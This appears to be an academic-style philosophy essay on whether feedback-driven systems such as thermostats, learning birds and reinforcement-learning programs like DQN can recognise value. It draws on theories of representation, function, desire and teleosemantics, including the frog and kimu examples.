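# Can a system that only changes in response to feedback recognise value?

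## What would it mean for a system to recognise value?

In the philosophy of mind, recognising value means representing something as good or bad, not merely moving toward or away from it. Water runs downhill without representing the valley as better than the peak, whereas a person who refuses a second drink because of an early start tomorrow has judged one option better than another. Many animals and machines fall between these cases. They change in response to feedback, which is information or effects that result from a system's actions and alter what it does next. Philosophers disagree about whether such change could ever amount to recognising value, and about what else a system would need.

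Part of the disagreement is old. Socrates perhaps held that to want something is to think it good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) notes. Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, has since made the disagreement a practical one too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple predictor can read a model's preferences from its internal activity, and concludes that such models have evaluative representations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) instead applies to language models a behavioural test that scientists often use for animals, in which a state counts as good or bad if the animal works to obtain or escape it. Whether either finding shows that a model recognises value depends on what recognising value requires.

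### Three systems that change with feedback

A household thermostat contains a part whose state varies with the temperature of the room. When the room is cold, that state switches the heating on. As the room warms, the state changes and switches the heating off. This feedback changes what the thermostat does next, but not how it responds to a given temperature.

When a bird learns to eat red pellets, the feedback changes the bird. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes how this would happen. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. The third system is DQN, a program presented by Mnih and colleagues in 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It receives the pixels on the screen and the score,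 and it outputs moves that a player could make with a joystick, without being told which move was right.

DQN learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system changes in response to *reward*, a number it receives after it acts. DQN's reward comes from the game score. A *policy* is the rule that determines how the system acts in each situation. A *value estimate* is the system's estimate, updated as it learns, of the total reward to expect from a situation or an action. Value estimates are useful because reward often comes late. A move may not change the score but still be the only way to reach the part of the game where points can be scored. Some learning methods adjust the policy directly without using value estimates, so a system that learns from reward does not necessarily have them.

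An onlooker can easily describe the thermostat as wanting warmth, the bird as wanting pellets and the program as wanting points. These descriptions predict well enough what each system will do, but they leave open whether anything inside it represents the warmth, pellets or points as *good*.

### Four senses of "recognising value"

The least demanding sense is **responsive change**, which requires only that feedback alters the system, whether or not the system represents anything. The thermostat, the bird and DQN all qualify. In this sense "recognise" is almost a figure of speech, as when people say that a lock recognises its key.

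A more demanding condition is having **a state that guides action and can fail in its job**. The bird's visual state now steers its pecking, and it fails at what it is supposed to do if a red bead sets it off and the bird pecks at the bead. There is now a standard of success, but not necessarily any assessment of how good things are. In a contrast case from Butlin's slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, past conditioning causes you to turn left when you reach a certain junction. Whatever state you enter at the junction guides the turn, but it need not involve any favourable or unfavourable attitude to the junction, the turn or the road beyond.

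The left turn lacks a **value variable**, a distinct internal state whose job is to stand for how good an option, object or situation is. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, draws a helpful comparison with economics. Neo-classical economists mostly treat value as a theoretical construct, on which people choose *as if* they were maximising some inner quantity. Neuroeconomists, who study choice through the brain, make the stronger claim that the brain actually assigns values to the alternatives, and that these values serve as a common currency for comparing things that otherwise have no common measure. They infer the values from people's choices and then look for neural signals that match. In one line of this work, the value people placed on a larger sum of money fell steadily as the task attached to it grew more demanding. A system could satisfy the neo-classical "as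 if" just by choosing consistently, but it has a value variable only if the neuroeconomists' claim, or its equivalent for a machine, is true of it.

A system can have a value variable without understanding what value is. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* defends the view that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue, but not *as such*. Adaptive value and disvalue are roughly how far something helps or harms an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. On this view, the pleasure of eating sugar can carry information about adaptive value even in an animal that has no idea of survival.

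The most demanding sense of recognising value is making a **value judgement**, a thought that applies the concept *good*, or a similar concept, to something. An example is the thought that it would be good to go to tonight's school meeting. A creature that can make value judgements can also judge its own wants, and conclude that the cigarette it craves would be bad for it. This sense is contentious when applied to animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, yet seem to have no concept of goodness. Either wanting does not involve representing things as good, or rats represent goodness without a concept of it, or they do not really want anything.

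Everyone agrees that feedback changes the bird, but they disagree about which of these senses is enough for recognising value. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "only" in "a system that only changes in response to feedback". Feedback is a process, and it may leave behind states that are richer than the process itself. A learner whose every change came from reward might still end up with a value variable, or conceivably with concepts. So showing that a system acquired everything it has through feedback does not show that it has nothing beyond responsive change.

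### Representation and the possibility of error

All but the weakest of these senses involve something that has a function, and the stronger ones plainly involve representation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be inaccurate or unfulfilled. Its *content* is the information or instruction it carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what gives a state any content at all from the question of what gives it one content rather than another. Both questions apply to the bird, whose visual state may represent nothing, or may represent redness, food, or something good to eat.

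Philosophers usually test whether a state is a representation by asking whether it could be in error. Mere correlation does not pass this test. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but is never mistaken about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the distinction in terms of truth, holding that information in this sense is always true, while a representation can be false and still be a representation.

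To allow for error, a theory of representation needs a standard that stays the same when the wrong thing causes a state. The theory that a state represents whatever causes it has no such standard, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. She seems to have mistaken the fox for a cat. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it must have meant "a cat or a small fox" all along, and Joan is right. The same reasoning turns every other apparent mistake into a correct representation.

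That standard might come from what a thing is *supposed* to do. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a frog whose tongue shoots out at flies and sometimes catches other flying debris. Catching debris counts as a mistake if the mechanism is there to catch flies. Biology already has standards of this sort, since a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Many philosophers explain this by the gland's history, and say that its *selected function* is the effect for which natural selection kept glands of that type. A thermostat can also fail, but its standard seems to come from the people who built it and use it. The three could not agree even about a hammer. Steve held that it is for pounding nails only because of people's intentions, while Ramana thought there was some fact about the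 hammer itself.

The test of possible error can also help settle what a state represents. Suppose the trained bird is given a red pellet laced with poison. If its visual state represents redness, the bird has made no error, because the pellet is red, but if the state represents something good to eat, the bird is wrong. So anyone who claims that a system represents value must explain how the system could mistake something bad for something good while correctly registering every fact about its colour, shape and position.

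Passing the test may not be enough, since a heart can fail at its job without being in error about anything. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, discusses William Ramsey's related worry about detectors. Ramsey observes that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we would not say that its role is to represent them. Many philosophers therefore also require that a representation be able to occur without its object, as when someone imagines a bagel with none in sight, and that attributing the representation explain something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example from artificial neural networks. A network may come close to computing what a simple circuit computes but treat two different inputs as the same. It is natural to call this misrepresentation, and the misrepresentation helps explain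 why the network then gives the wrong answer.

### Descriptive, directive and evaluative content

Representations can go wrong in different ways because they have different kinds of content. *Descriptive* content, such as "There is a red pellet here", concerns how things are and can be true or false. *Directive* content (sometimes called imperative), such as "Eat the red pellet", concerns what to do and can be fulfilled or not. *Evaluative* content, such as "This pellet is good", concerns how good or bad something is.

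Maps and memories have descriptive content. Ward's everyday examples of directive content include furniture assembly instructions and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner, which show travellers where to stand. A state may have both kinds of content at once. Ruth Millikan calls a simple state of this sort a *pushmi-pullyu representation*. The bird's visual state might be one, with content something like "red pellet here, so eat".

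Evaluative content is harder to place because it seems capable of being wrong, like a description, but also bears on what to do, like an instruction. Philosophers of pleasure disagree about this. Carruthers (2023) explains that evaluativists take pleasure to represent goodness, while imperativists take it to be a command with the content "more of this!" In the evaluativist theory, pleasure represents goodness non-conceptually, registering it as an amount, somewhat as the height of a mercury column registers temperature. Evaluative content is therefore a wider category than value judgement, since a creature could have a state with such content without ever thinking "this is good".

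### Three uses of the word "value"

Sometimes "value" means what is *in fact good*, whatever anyone thinks of it. Clean water has value for a child even if the child would rather have lemonade. In ordinary English, "recognise" fits this sense, because a person can recognise only what is there. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the weaker achievement of representing something as good, rightly or wrongly.

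Value can also mean *what an agent cares about*. A gambler values the next bet in this sense, even if it is bad for the gambler and everyone else. People can also care about things without believing them good, or believe things good without caring about them, so this sense does not reduce to value judgement either.

The third use is a technical one from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the total reward to expect from it under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. Haas explains how value differs from reward with the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has high value because it is a necessary step toward drinking the coffee, which is rewarding. This value depends on the policy, so grinding has no such value for someone who always grinds the beans and then leaves for work without brewing them.

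The technical definition of reward doesn't require it to be good. The researcher who builds the program decides what earns reward, and uses it to convey what the program should achieve. If the researcher reversed the sign of the score, DQN would learn to lose, and its value estimates would be highest where defeat was nearest. The psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield describe a "paradox of reward" in animals. No outside party awards an animal points for its actions, and the taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensation, so the animal must somehow supply the reward itself. In both animals and programs, a value estimate is primarily a forecast of reward, and we need a further argument to call it a representation of what is good or of what the system cares about.

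### Three families of answer

On *dispositional* accounts, whether a system recognises value depends on how it now tends to behave. The most widely held theory of desire says that to want something is to have a standing tendency to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and an account of valuing can take the same form.

*Teleosemantic* accounts hold that a state's content depends on the function the state was selected for, and so on its history. That history need not be evolutionary. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that an artificial system's states can acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success and failure.

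On accounts that *require a value judgement*, a system recognises value only if it can apply the concept *good*, or a similar one, however well adapted its behaviour is.

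## Is a tendency to correct oneself already a way of valuing?

Dispositional accounts hold that only present tendencies matter. If that is right, the thermostat is a serious candidate for valuing warmth, because it corrects the room's temperature, and self-correction can look like a sign of purpose.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave this idea its modern form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept by defining it through outward behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself has none because its hands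 are not moving toward a final condition.

Some purposeful behaviour is controlled by negative feedback, in which how far the object is from its goal determines what it does next. Signals from the goal restrict movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for this kind of behaviour, though it traditionally refers to explanation by ends. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is too fast for signals from the frog to alter it.

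Based on this definition, Rosenblueth and colleagues also proposed that the main job of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that chases a moving light with poorly damped feedback will overshoot, swing back too far, and miss by more each time. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when asked to lift a glass of water to their mouth. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

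Later writers made the thermostat a stock example, though "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not discuss it. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees controls the boiler, so the behaviour is teleological in the paper's sense.

The definition doesn't mention value. To infer valuing from purpose, one would have to add that the thermostat treats 20 degrees as better than 15 because it acts to replace 15 with 20. A simple on-off thermostat offers little support for this, because it registers only whether the room is below the setting. It responds the same way to 19 degrees as to 5, and nothing in it ranks 19 above 5. A controller that burns more gas the further the room is below the setting does at least have such a ranking.

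### The missing goal and the surplus of goals

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a motionless object is behaving whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly appealing to human purposes.

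Rosenblueth and Wiener, replying to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or sensors and controls steered the car. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites another of their examples, a weapon that homes in on innocent victims against its designer's intentions. If killing them is the weapon's goal, that goal cannot have come from those intentions.

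Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two difficulties that have proved harder to answer. The first is the missing goal object: if having a goal means approaching a correlation with some other object, that object has to exist. But a man digging for treasure that nobody buried still has a goal, even though there is no treasure to send him signals.

A thermostat can also fail to reach its goal. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, but a window sticks open in January and the room never gets above 14, even with the boiler running all night. The room is never at 20 degrees, so that state cannot supply any feedback. The difference between the present temperature and the setting controls the boiler, so it is natural to treat the setting as the goal. Garson reports in *Function and Teleology* that some defenders of the feedback theory took this approach, arguing that a system is goal-directed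 because an internal representation of the goal governs it, whether or not it ever reaches the goal. But the theory was meant to define purpose by outward behaviour, and it now needs an account of representation. Garson points out that this account cannot appeal to functions if the theory explains functions by their contribution to goals.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit too many goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird. The fact that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't show that it was waiting for one, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and nobody thinks it was waiting for cream.

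If a lamp next to a thermostat warms the air around its sensor to 20 degrees, the heating goes off and the room falls to 12. The thermostat is failing if its goal was a warm room, but succeeding if its goal was a warm sensor. Ordinarily, the room and the sensor reach 20 degrees together, so the thermostat's past behaviour fits both hypotheses about its goal.

### Could better counterfactuals fix the goal?

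Later philosophers, especially Ernest Nagel, described goal-directed systems by two broader features. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon that adjusts its flight as its prey dodges is both plastic and persistent.

A ball in a bowl also tends to correct itself, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever something disturbs it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases from goal-directed systems by requiring that a system's parts can vary independently. If you disconnect a steam engine from its governor, the device that regulates its speed, the engine can run at any speed whatever the speed of the governor's arms. The forces on the ball can't vary independently, because the laws of motion fix how they relate to each other. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024)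 considers counting the ball as goal-directed to a very low degree, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees. A thermostat counts as goal-directed on either approach.

These marks also give a way to decide whether the thermostat's goal concerns the room or the sensor. The thermostat compensates for anything that cools the sensor, but not for anything that cools the room while leaving the sensor warm. Persistence therefore favours the view that its goal concerns only the small pocket of air around the sensor. On that reading, the lamp has not fooled the thermostat. The marks were meant to identify the system's goal, but they pick out one that it can hardly be wrong about, and being able to go wrong was the test for representing anything.

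Failure is a problem for the counterfactuals too. Suppose a cat is after a mouse, but its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. Then it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, although catching one is its goal. Tugby argues that adding "provided nothing gets in the way" doesn't help, because the proviso is either endless, if we have to list every possible obstacle, or trivial, if an obstacle is just whatever stops the outcome. For the thermostat, the trivial version would be that the room would reach 20 degrees unless something stopped it, which would be equally true with a brick in place of the thermostat. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of certain complex systems, one that explains the counterfactuals rather than consisting in them.

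### Desire as a disposition

The dispositional theory of desire accounts for failure by including the agent's beliefs. Robert Stalnaker gives the standard formula in *Inquiry* (1984), on which a person desires *p* if they have a disposition to do things that would help to make *p* the case, supposing that their beliefs are true. This covers the treasure hunter, who digs where there would be treasure if his map were right. The thermostat with the lamp beside it might also count as desiring a warm room and falsely believing that the room is warm.

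The thermostat might equally count as desiring a warm sensor and correctly believing that it has one. Belief and desire produce behaviour together, so a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave behaviour the same. Stalnaker recognised this and added that a belief must also vary with the state of affairs it is about. This requirement does not help much with the thermostat, because the state of the sensor varies with both the room's temperature and its own.

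Michael Smith's version in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends on the idea of *direction of fit*, which philosophers usually trace to a story by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Many philosophers concluded that a belief ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit a desire.

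Smith replaced the "ought" with two dispositions. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes its owner to bring *p* about.

A digital thermostat matches this description well. It stores a reading and a setting. When the room cools from 20 degrees to 17, the reading of 20 disappears, while the setting of 20 remains and switches on the boiler. So the reading behaves like a belief in Smith's account, and the setting like a desire. An older thermostat fits less well. Its metal strip bends as the room cools, which closes the switch, so the same state tracks the cold and drives the heating. That state is closer to Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representation, with the content "too cold, so heat", than to a separate belief and desire.

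In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Frost (2012) argues that Smith's account fails even for people. My desire that the car be red *now* tends to fade when I see that it is blue. My belief in a friend's innocence, after years of trust, can survive a good deal of apparent evidence against it. Smith's definitions also allow a hybrid state that gives way to contrary perception, as a belief does, and moves its owner to act, as a desire does.

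Frost also reports an objection from David Sobel and David Copp that matters more for machines. Smith explains belief by how it responds to perception, but a perception can play this role only if it is already a response to evidence, and so already has the direction of fit that Smith is trying to explain. Calling the thermostat's reading a belief assumes that the sensor's signal is a perception that the room is cold, which is part of what we are trying to determine.

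Even if the theory survives all this and the thermostat has a minimal desire for warmth, it does not follow that the thermostat values warmth. Smith does not equate desiring with valuing even in people. On his view, to value something is to believe it desirable, which means believing that one would desire it if one were fully rational.

### Is a useful pattern of prediction enough?

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If we can reliably predict what a system does from the intentional stance,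 then for Dennett it has beliefs and desires, and it is a mistake to look for a further fact about whether it *really* has them. The 1943 definition partly anticipated this view by calling behaviour purposeful if one "may" interpret it as directed to a goal.

Critics say that it is far too generous to credit a thermostat with beliefs. We can predict that a thermostat will switch off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. But we can predict by the same method that a lectern will stay where it is, because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett, who raises the lectern example himself, answers that attributing beliefs to it gives us no predictive power we did not already have. Attributing beliefs to a person gives us far more. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body might predict each movement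 of her hand, but still miss that she would have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or by shouting across the room.

Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a borderline case, and his reply is also relevant to the lamp. The same device could regulate a water tank or a car's speed if we wired it up differently, so there is little reason to say that its inner state is about rooms in particular. If we gave it several ways of sensing warmth, a camera to check whether anyone is at home, and the ability to order fuel, each addition would reduce the number of situations that could produce the same behaviour. It would also become harder to maintain that the system's inner state is only about the air around one sensor. Dennett sees no point in this series at which real belief suddenly begins. Researchers have since turned his idea into formal measures of how goal-directed a machine is.

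This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it does less to show that a system values anything. When we take the intentional stance, we credit a system with wanting what it considers good for itself. The word "good" is part of our method of prediction, and it would be just as useful for predicting a system that had no state with evaluative content, so long as the system's behaviour followed the pattern. Dennett would say that having such a state is nothing more than behaving in that pattern, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks that evaluation is a particular kind of inner state.

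### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man who, other things being equal, tries to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He does not want to hear anything, he has no further purpose in turning it on, and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on.

Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on radios meets Stalnaker's condition for desire, because the man acts in ways that would get radios turned on if his beliefs were true. It also meets Smith's, since the man's urge persists when he sees a silent radio and leads him to turn it on. Yet he seems to have no reason to turn on radios, and his disposition does not make his behaviour any more sensible. Quinn used the case to argue against the view that desires, understood as mere dispositions, can make an action rational. He thought the man would have to see something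 good in what he does.

The case shows that being disposed to bring something about is not enough for valuing it, even if the disposition operates through beliefs and adapts to circumstances. It does not show that a creature must be able to judge things good before it can value them, because the man can make such judgements but does not make one about radios. His relation to radios is much like the thermostat's relation to warmth, so if he doesn't value radios being on, the thermostat's corrections are no evidence that it values warmth.

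One reply open to dispositional theorists is to accept the case and limit the theory. They can say that the man does desire that radios be on, but that desiring something is different from valuing it or having good reasons for it. People often act for a purpose without thinking about their reasons. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill gives the example of someone who runs for the last bus without being aware of whether she hopes to reach it before it leaves or to have the driver see her and wait. But the runner has reasons even if she is not attending to them, whereas the radio man has no comparable reasons to uncover. This reply keeps the theory as an account of desire but gives up the claim that it is also an account of valuing.

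A more ambitious reply is that Quinn describes too few dispositions. Someone who really cared about radios being on would also notice silent ones more readily, enjoy hearing one come on, feel disappointed if it broke, and give up other things to get it repaired. If the man had all these dispositions, it would be much less odd to say that he values radios being on. A critic can respond that it is the pleasure that makes the difference, because what we take pleasure in seems good to us. But if pleasure is just a set of dispositions, it is hard to see why adding it should make the difference. I think the fuller description weakens Quinn's example, but it doesn't help show that a thermostat values anything, since a thermostat has none of these further dispositions.

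### Desiring to desire

David Lewis argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires a drug's euphoria without valuing it. Even apart from the costs and risks, he hates having that desire. The radio man may well fail this test, since he might be glad to lose his urge.

Lewis then uses valuing to define value. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we imagine vividly and thoroughly what it would be like to have it. "We" refers to the speaker and relevantly similar others, so different populations could turn out to have different values. The definition allows people to be wrong about what is valuable, without appealing to anyone's history. For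 example, someone who desires to desire fame, and so values it, may lose that second-order desire after imagining a famous life in detail. In that case, they may have been wrong to value fame.

A feedback system might meet these conditions. Some heating systems have two loops. An inner loop keeps the water in the radiators at a target temperature, and an outer loop raises or lowers that target in response to an outdoor sensor. If a tendency to keep the water at 50 degrees is a desire for water at 50 degrees, then the outer loop's tendency to keep the target at 50 looks like a desire to have that desire. A theorist who already accepts that a thermostat has desires cannot easily deny that the heating system has this second desire too.

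Requiring that the second-order desire not be merely a means to something else would separate the addict, who objects to the craving itself, from the outer loop, which sets the target only to keep the house warm. But a desire that meets this requirement might still be an urge like the one for radios. A man could be disposed to preserve his urge to turn on radios and yet see nothing good in having it. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson made a related objection to Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will, arguing that a desire about another desire is still only a desire, and that its higher order does not explain why it should represent the person's own view.

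Imaginative acquaintance is a harder condition for a machine to meet, although Lewis requires it for something to *be* a value, not for someone to value it. A heating system cannot imagine anything. If we asked what it would be disposed to value if it could, we would be asking about a different system.

Some learning programs use a model of the world to simulate and compare outcomes before they act. More simulation can correct their choices, but usually only their choices of means, because the score they use to compare outcomes stays fixed. In Lewis's account, fully imagining a thing can change whether one desires to desire it. To meet that standard, a machine would have to be able to revise its score after exploring what pursuing it would be like. Feedback might produce such a machine, but the heating system is not one, because its outer loop follows a fixed formula.

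## How could a history of selection make a state be about what is good?

A thermostat's present tendencies do not determine whether its goal is a warm room or warm air around its sensor. Teleosemantic theories appeal to the past instead, explaining the content of a system's internal states by what its parts were selected to do. Natural selection tends to keep traits that have been good for organisms, so this approach might also explain how a state could be about what is good for an animal.

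### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat. These present effects don't show which is the heart's function, but its history does. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why animals still have hearts. The noise didn't help, so pumping is the heart's selected function and thumping is a side effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Karen Neander, one of the main defenders of this idea. Roughly, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Inclusive fitness covers an organism's own reproduction and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. A stopped heart or a damaged pineal gland therefore keeps its function. But a part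 can lose its function over many generations. An emu's wings are no longer for flying, although its distant ancestors' wings were, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

Larry Wright's earlier definition was looser: roughly, Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The encyclopedia describes a counterexample that Wright came to accept. A man grips a pole, and electricity running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, so letting the current through would be its function. Wright now adds that the effect must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. So the notion of a function already involves some kind of benefit. But this benefit is only a contribution to fitness, which doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen without further premises.

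### How a function gives a state content

Millikan's theory starts with a *producer*, which makes a state, and a *consumer*, which uses it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, illustrate it with beavers. A beaver that senses danger (the producer) slaps its tail, and the beavers that hear the slap (the consumers) take cover. Taking cover has helped beavers only when there was danger, so danger is part of the explanation of how this response succeeded in the past. Millikan calls such a condition a *Normal condition*, with a capital N because it concerns past success and not what usually happens. On her theory, the slap represents danger because danger is the Normal condition for taking cover.

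A beaver's tail slap represents danger and not oxygen, though beavers also need oxygen to reach safety. Millikan's reason is that a representation belongs to a system in which variations in the state correspond to variations in the world. The time and place of the slaps vary with the time and place of danger, not with the supply of oxygen. Honeybee dances are a clearer case, because each change in the dance corresponds to a change in the nectar's position relative to the hive and the sun. This correspondence gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

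*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a rule for working out what a state represents. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear their eagle call. The call means "eagle" because looking up is appropriate when there is an eagle. It would mean this even if clouds and low-flying aircraft set off most of the calls. Natural selection could favour monkeys whose eagle calls were nearly always wrong, because a false alarm only wastes a glance, while missing an eagle may be fatal.

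Millikan looks for the condition that explains past successes, and Papineau looks for the condition that makes the behaviour appropriate. The two conditions are usually the same, because Papineau also uses past selection to determine the behaviour's end.

The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga points out that this distinction is harder to apply to complex brains than to pairs of animals. Many brain states have no direct link to the senses or to behaviour, and information travels in several directions at once. Researchers disagree, for example, about which of two areas involved in recognising faces sends its results to the other. Artiga thinks such questions have answers, but that teleosemantics needs better models of complicated circuits. He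 takes these models from evolutionary game theory.

### Desires and the results they exist to produce

A heart's pumping circulates oxygen and helps the animal survive. Papineau takes only the pumping to be the heart's *specific* function, meaning the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have as a component of a larger system. He reasons that a heart that pumps has done its job even if faulty lungs leave the blood without oxygen.

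He treats desires in the same way. A desire's content is the result it has the function of producing. The desire for water has the function of getting water into the body, and it has fulfilled that function even if the stomach then malfunctions. Ryder and colleagues explain that Millikan likewise takes the content of a desire to be the state of affairs it is supposed to bring about. Beliefs then get their content from the desires they work with. For example, a desire for food and some belief might together cause a person to go to the fridge. If going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, then the person believes that there is food in the fridge.

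Many desires do not fit this pattern easily. Wanting rain tomorrow does nothing to bring rain. The desire to smoke does cause smoking, but natural selection has not favoured it for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to wear two carrots as horns and dance around a magnolia tree. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so the desire has no record of success. Defenders of the selection account can answer that people assemble such desires from concepts that do have a history. Millikan also allows for *derived* functions. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has turned before, and the colour still has the function of hiding it, because the mechanism that produces the colour has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Functions can also come from learning.

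However these cases turn out, on this account thirst directs the animal to get water without evaluating whether the water is good. Thirst fails if the animal gets no water, but not if the water it gets is poisoned. To be wrong about what is good, the animal would need a state with different content.

### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is the frog, which snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving, so it catches flies but sometimes debris. Its visual system enters a certain state before each snap. That state might represent something small, dark and moving, or a fly, or food, or something good for the frog.

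Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which of these candidates a state is about. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection can favour a trait for one effect and not for another that always accompanies it, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the noise they make. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog's mechanism helped through a series of steps, none of which is a side effect. It responded to small, dark, moving things and so caught insects, which nourished the frog and helped it to reproduce.

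Neander argues that the state represents something small, dark and moving. Natural selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it, and a frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value. On this view, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt makes no visual mistake, even though it gets no food. Frogs can still make other mistakes. For example, according to the encyclopedia, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander also thinks her answer fits vision science, according to which animals represent the hidden properties of things only after representing their visible surfaces.

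For Millikan, the state's content is frog food. The frog's digestive system is one consumer of the state, and it helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped.

Papineau argues that the frog's signal represents the fly. He used to think that its content was indeterminate, because the same signal helps the frog catch prey, fill its stomach and nourish its body. He now argues that the signal belongs to the prey-catching system. We can explain how a frog fills its stomach by saying that one system catches prey and another swallows it, without mentioning the signal. We need the signal only to explain how the frog catches prey. The specific function of the prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, since it has done its job even if the frog cannot swallow them. Papineau takes the idea of specific functions from Neander, who used it to reach a different answer.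 He thinks she wrongly assumed that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy mechanism fail.

Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how strange a state's content can be if benefit determines it. Creatures called kimu have one predator, the snorf, which hunts them in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice and approach red things, so they climb the hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, their state represents the absence of snorf, not redness, because only the absence of snorf explains why the behaviour helped. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among snorf, it would approach them.

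Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent food, since nutritiousness is invisible. Papineau suspects that people who find the result absurd are imagining kimu with richer vision than the story gives them. If their visual states also helped them find apples and avoid blood, "red" might be the right content, but if the state only keeps them away from snorf, he sees little wrong with reading it as "snorf-free".

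### Is "good for me" part of the content?

"Snorf-free" is close to "safe", and "food" is close to "good to eat", so the theory may already seem to explain how a state can have evaluative content. Papineau rejects the further suggestion that the frog's state represents a "reproduction enhancer". The suggestion arises because catching insects was useful only if the frog digested them, and digesting them was useful only if it led to offspring. But promoting reproduction is not the specific function of the prey-catching system, which shares that function with the stomach, the heart and every other useful part.

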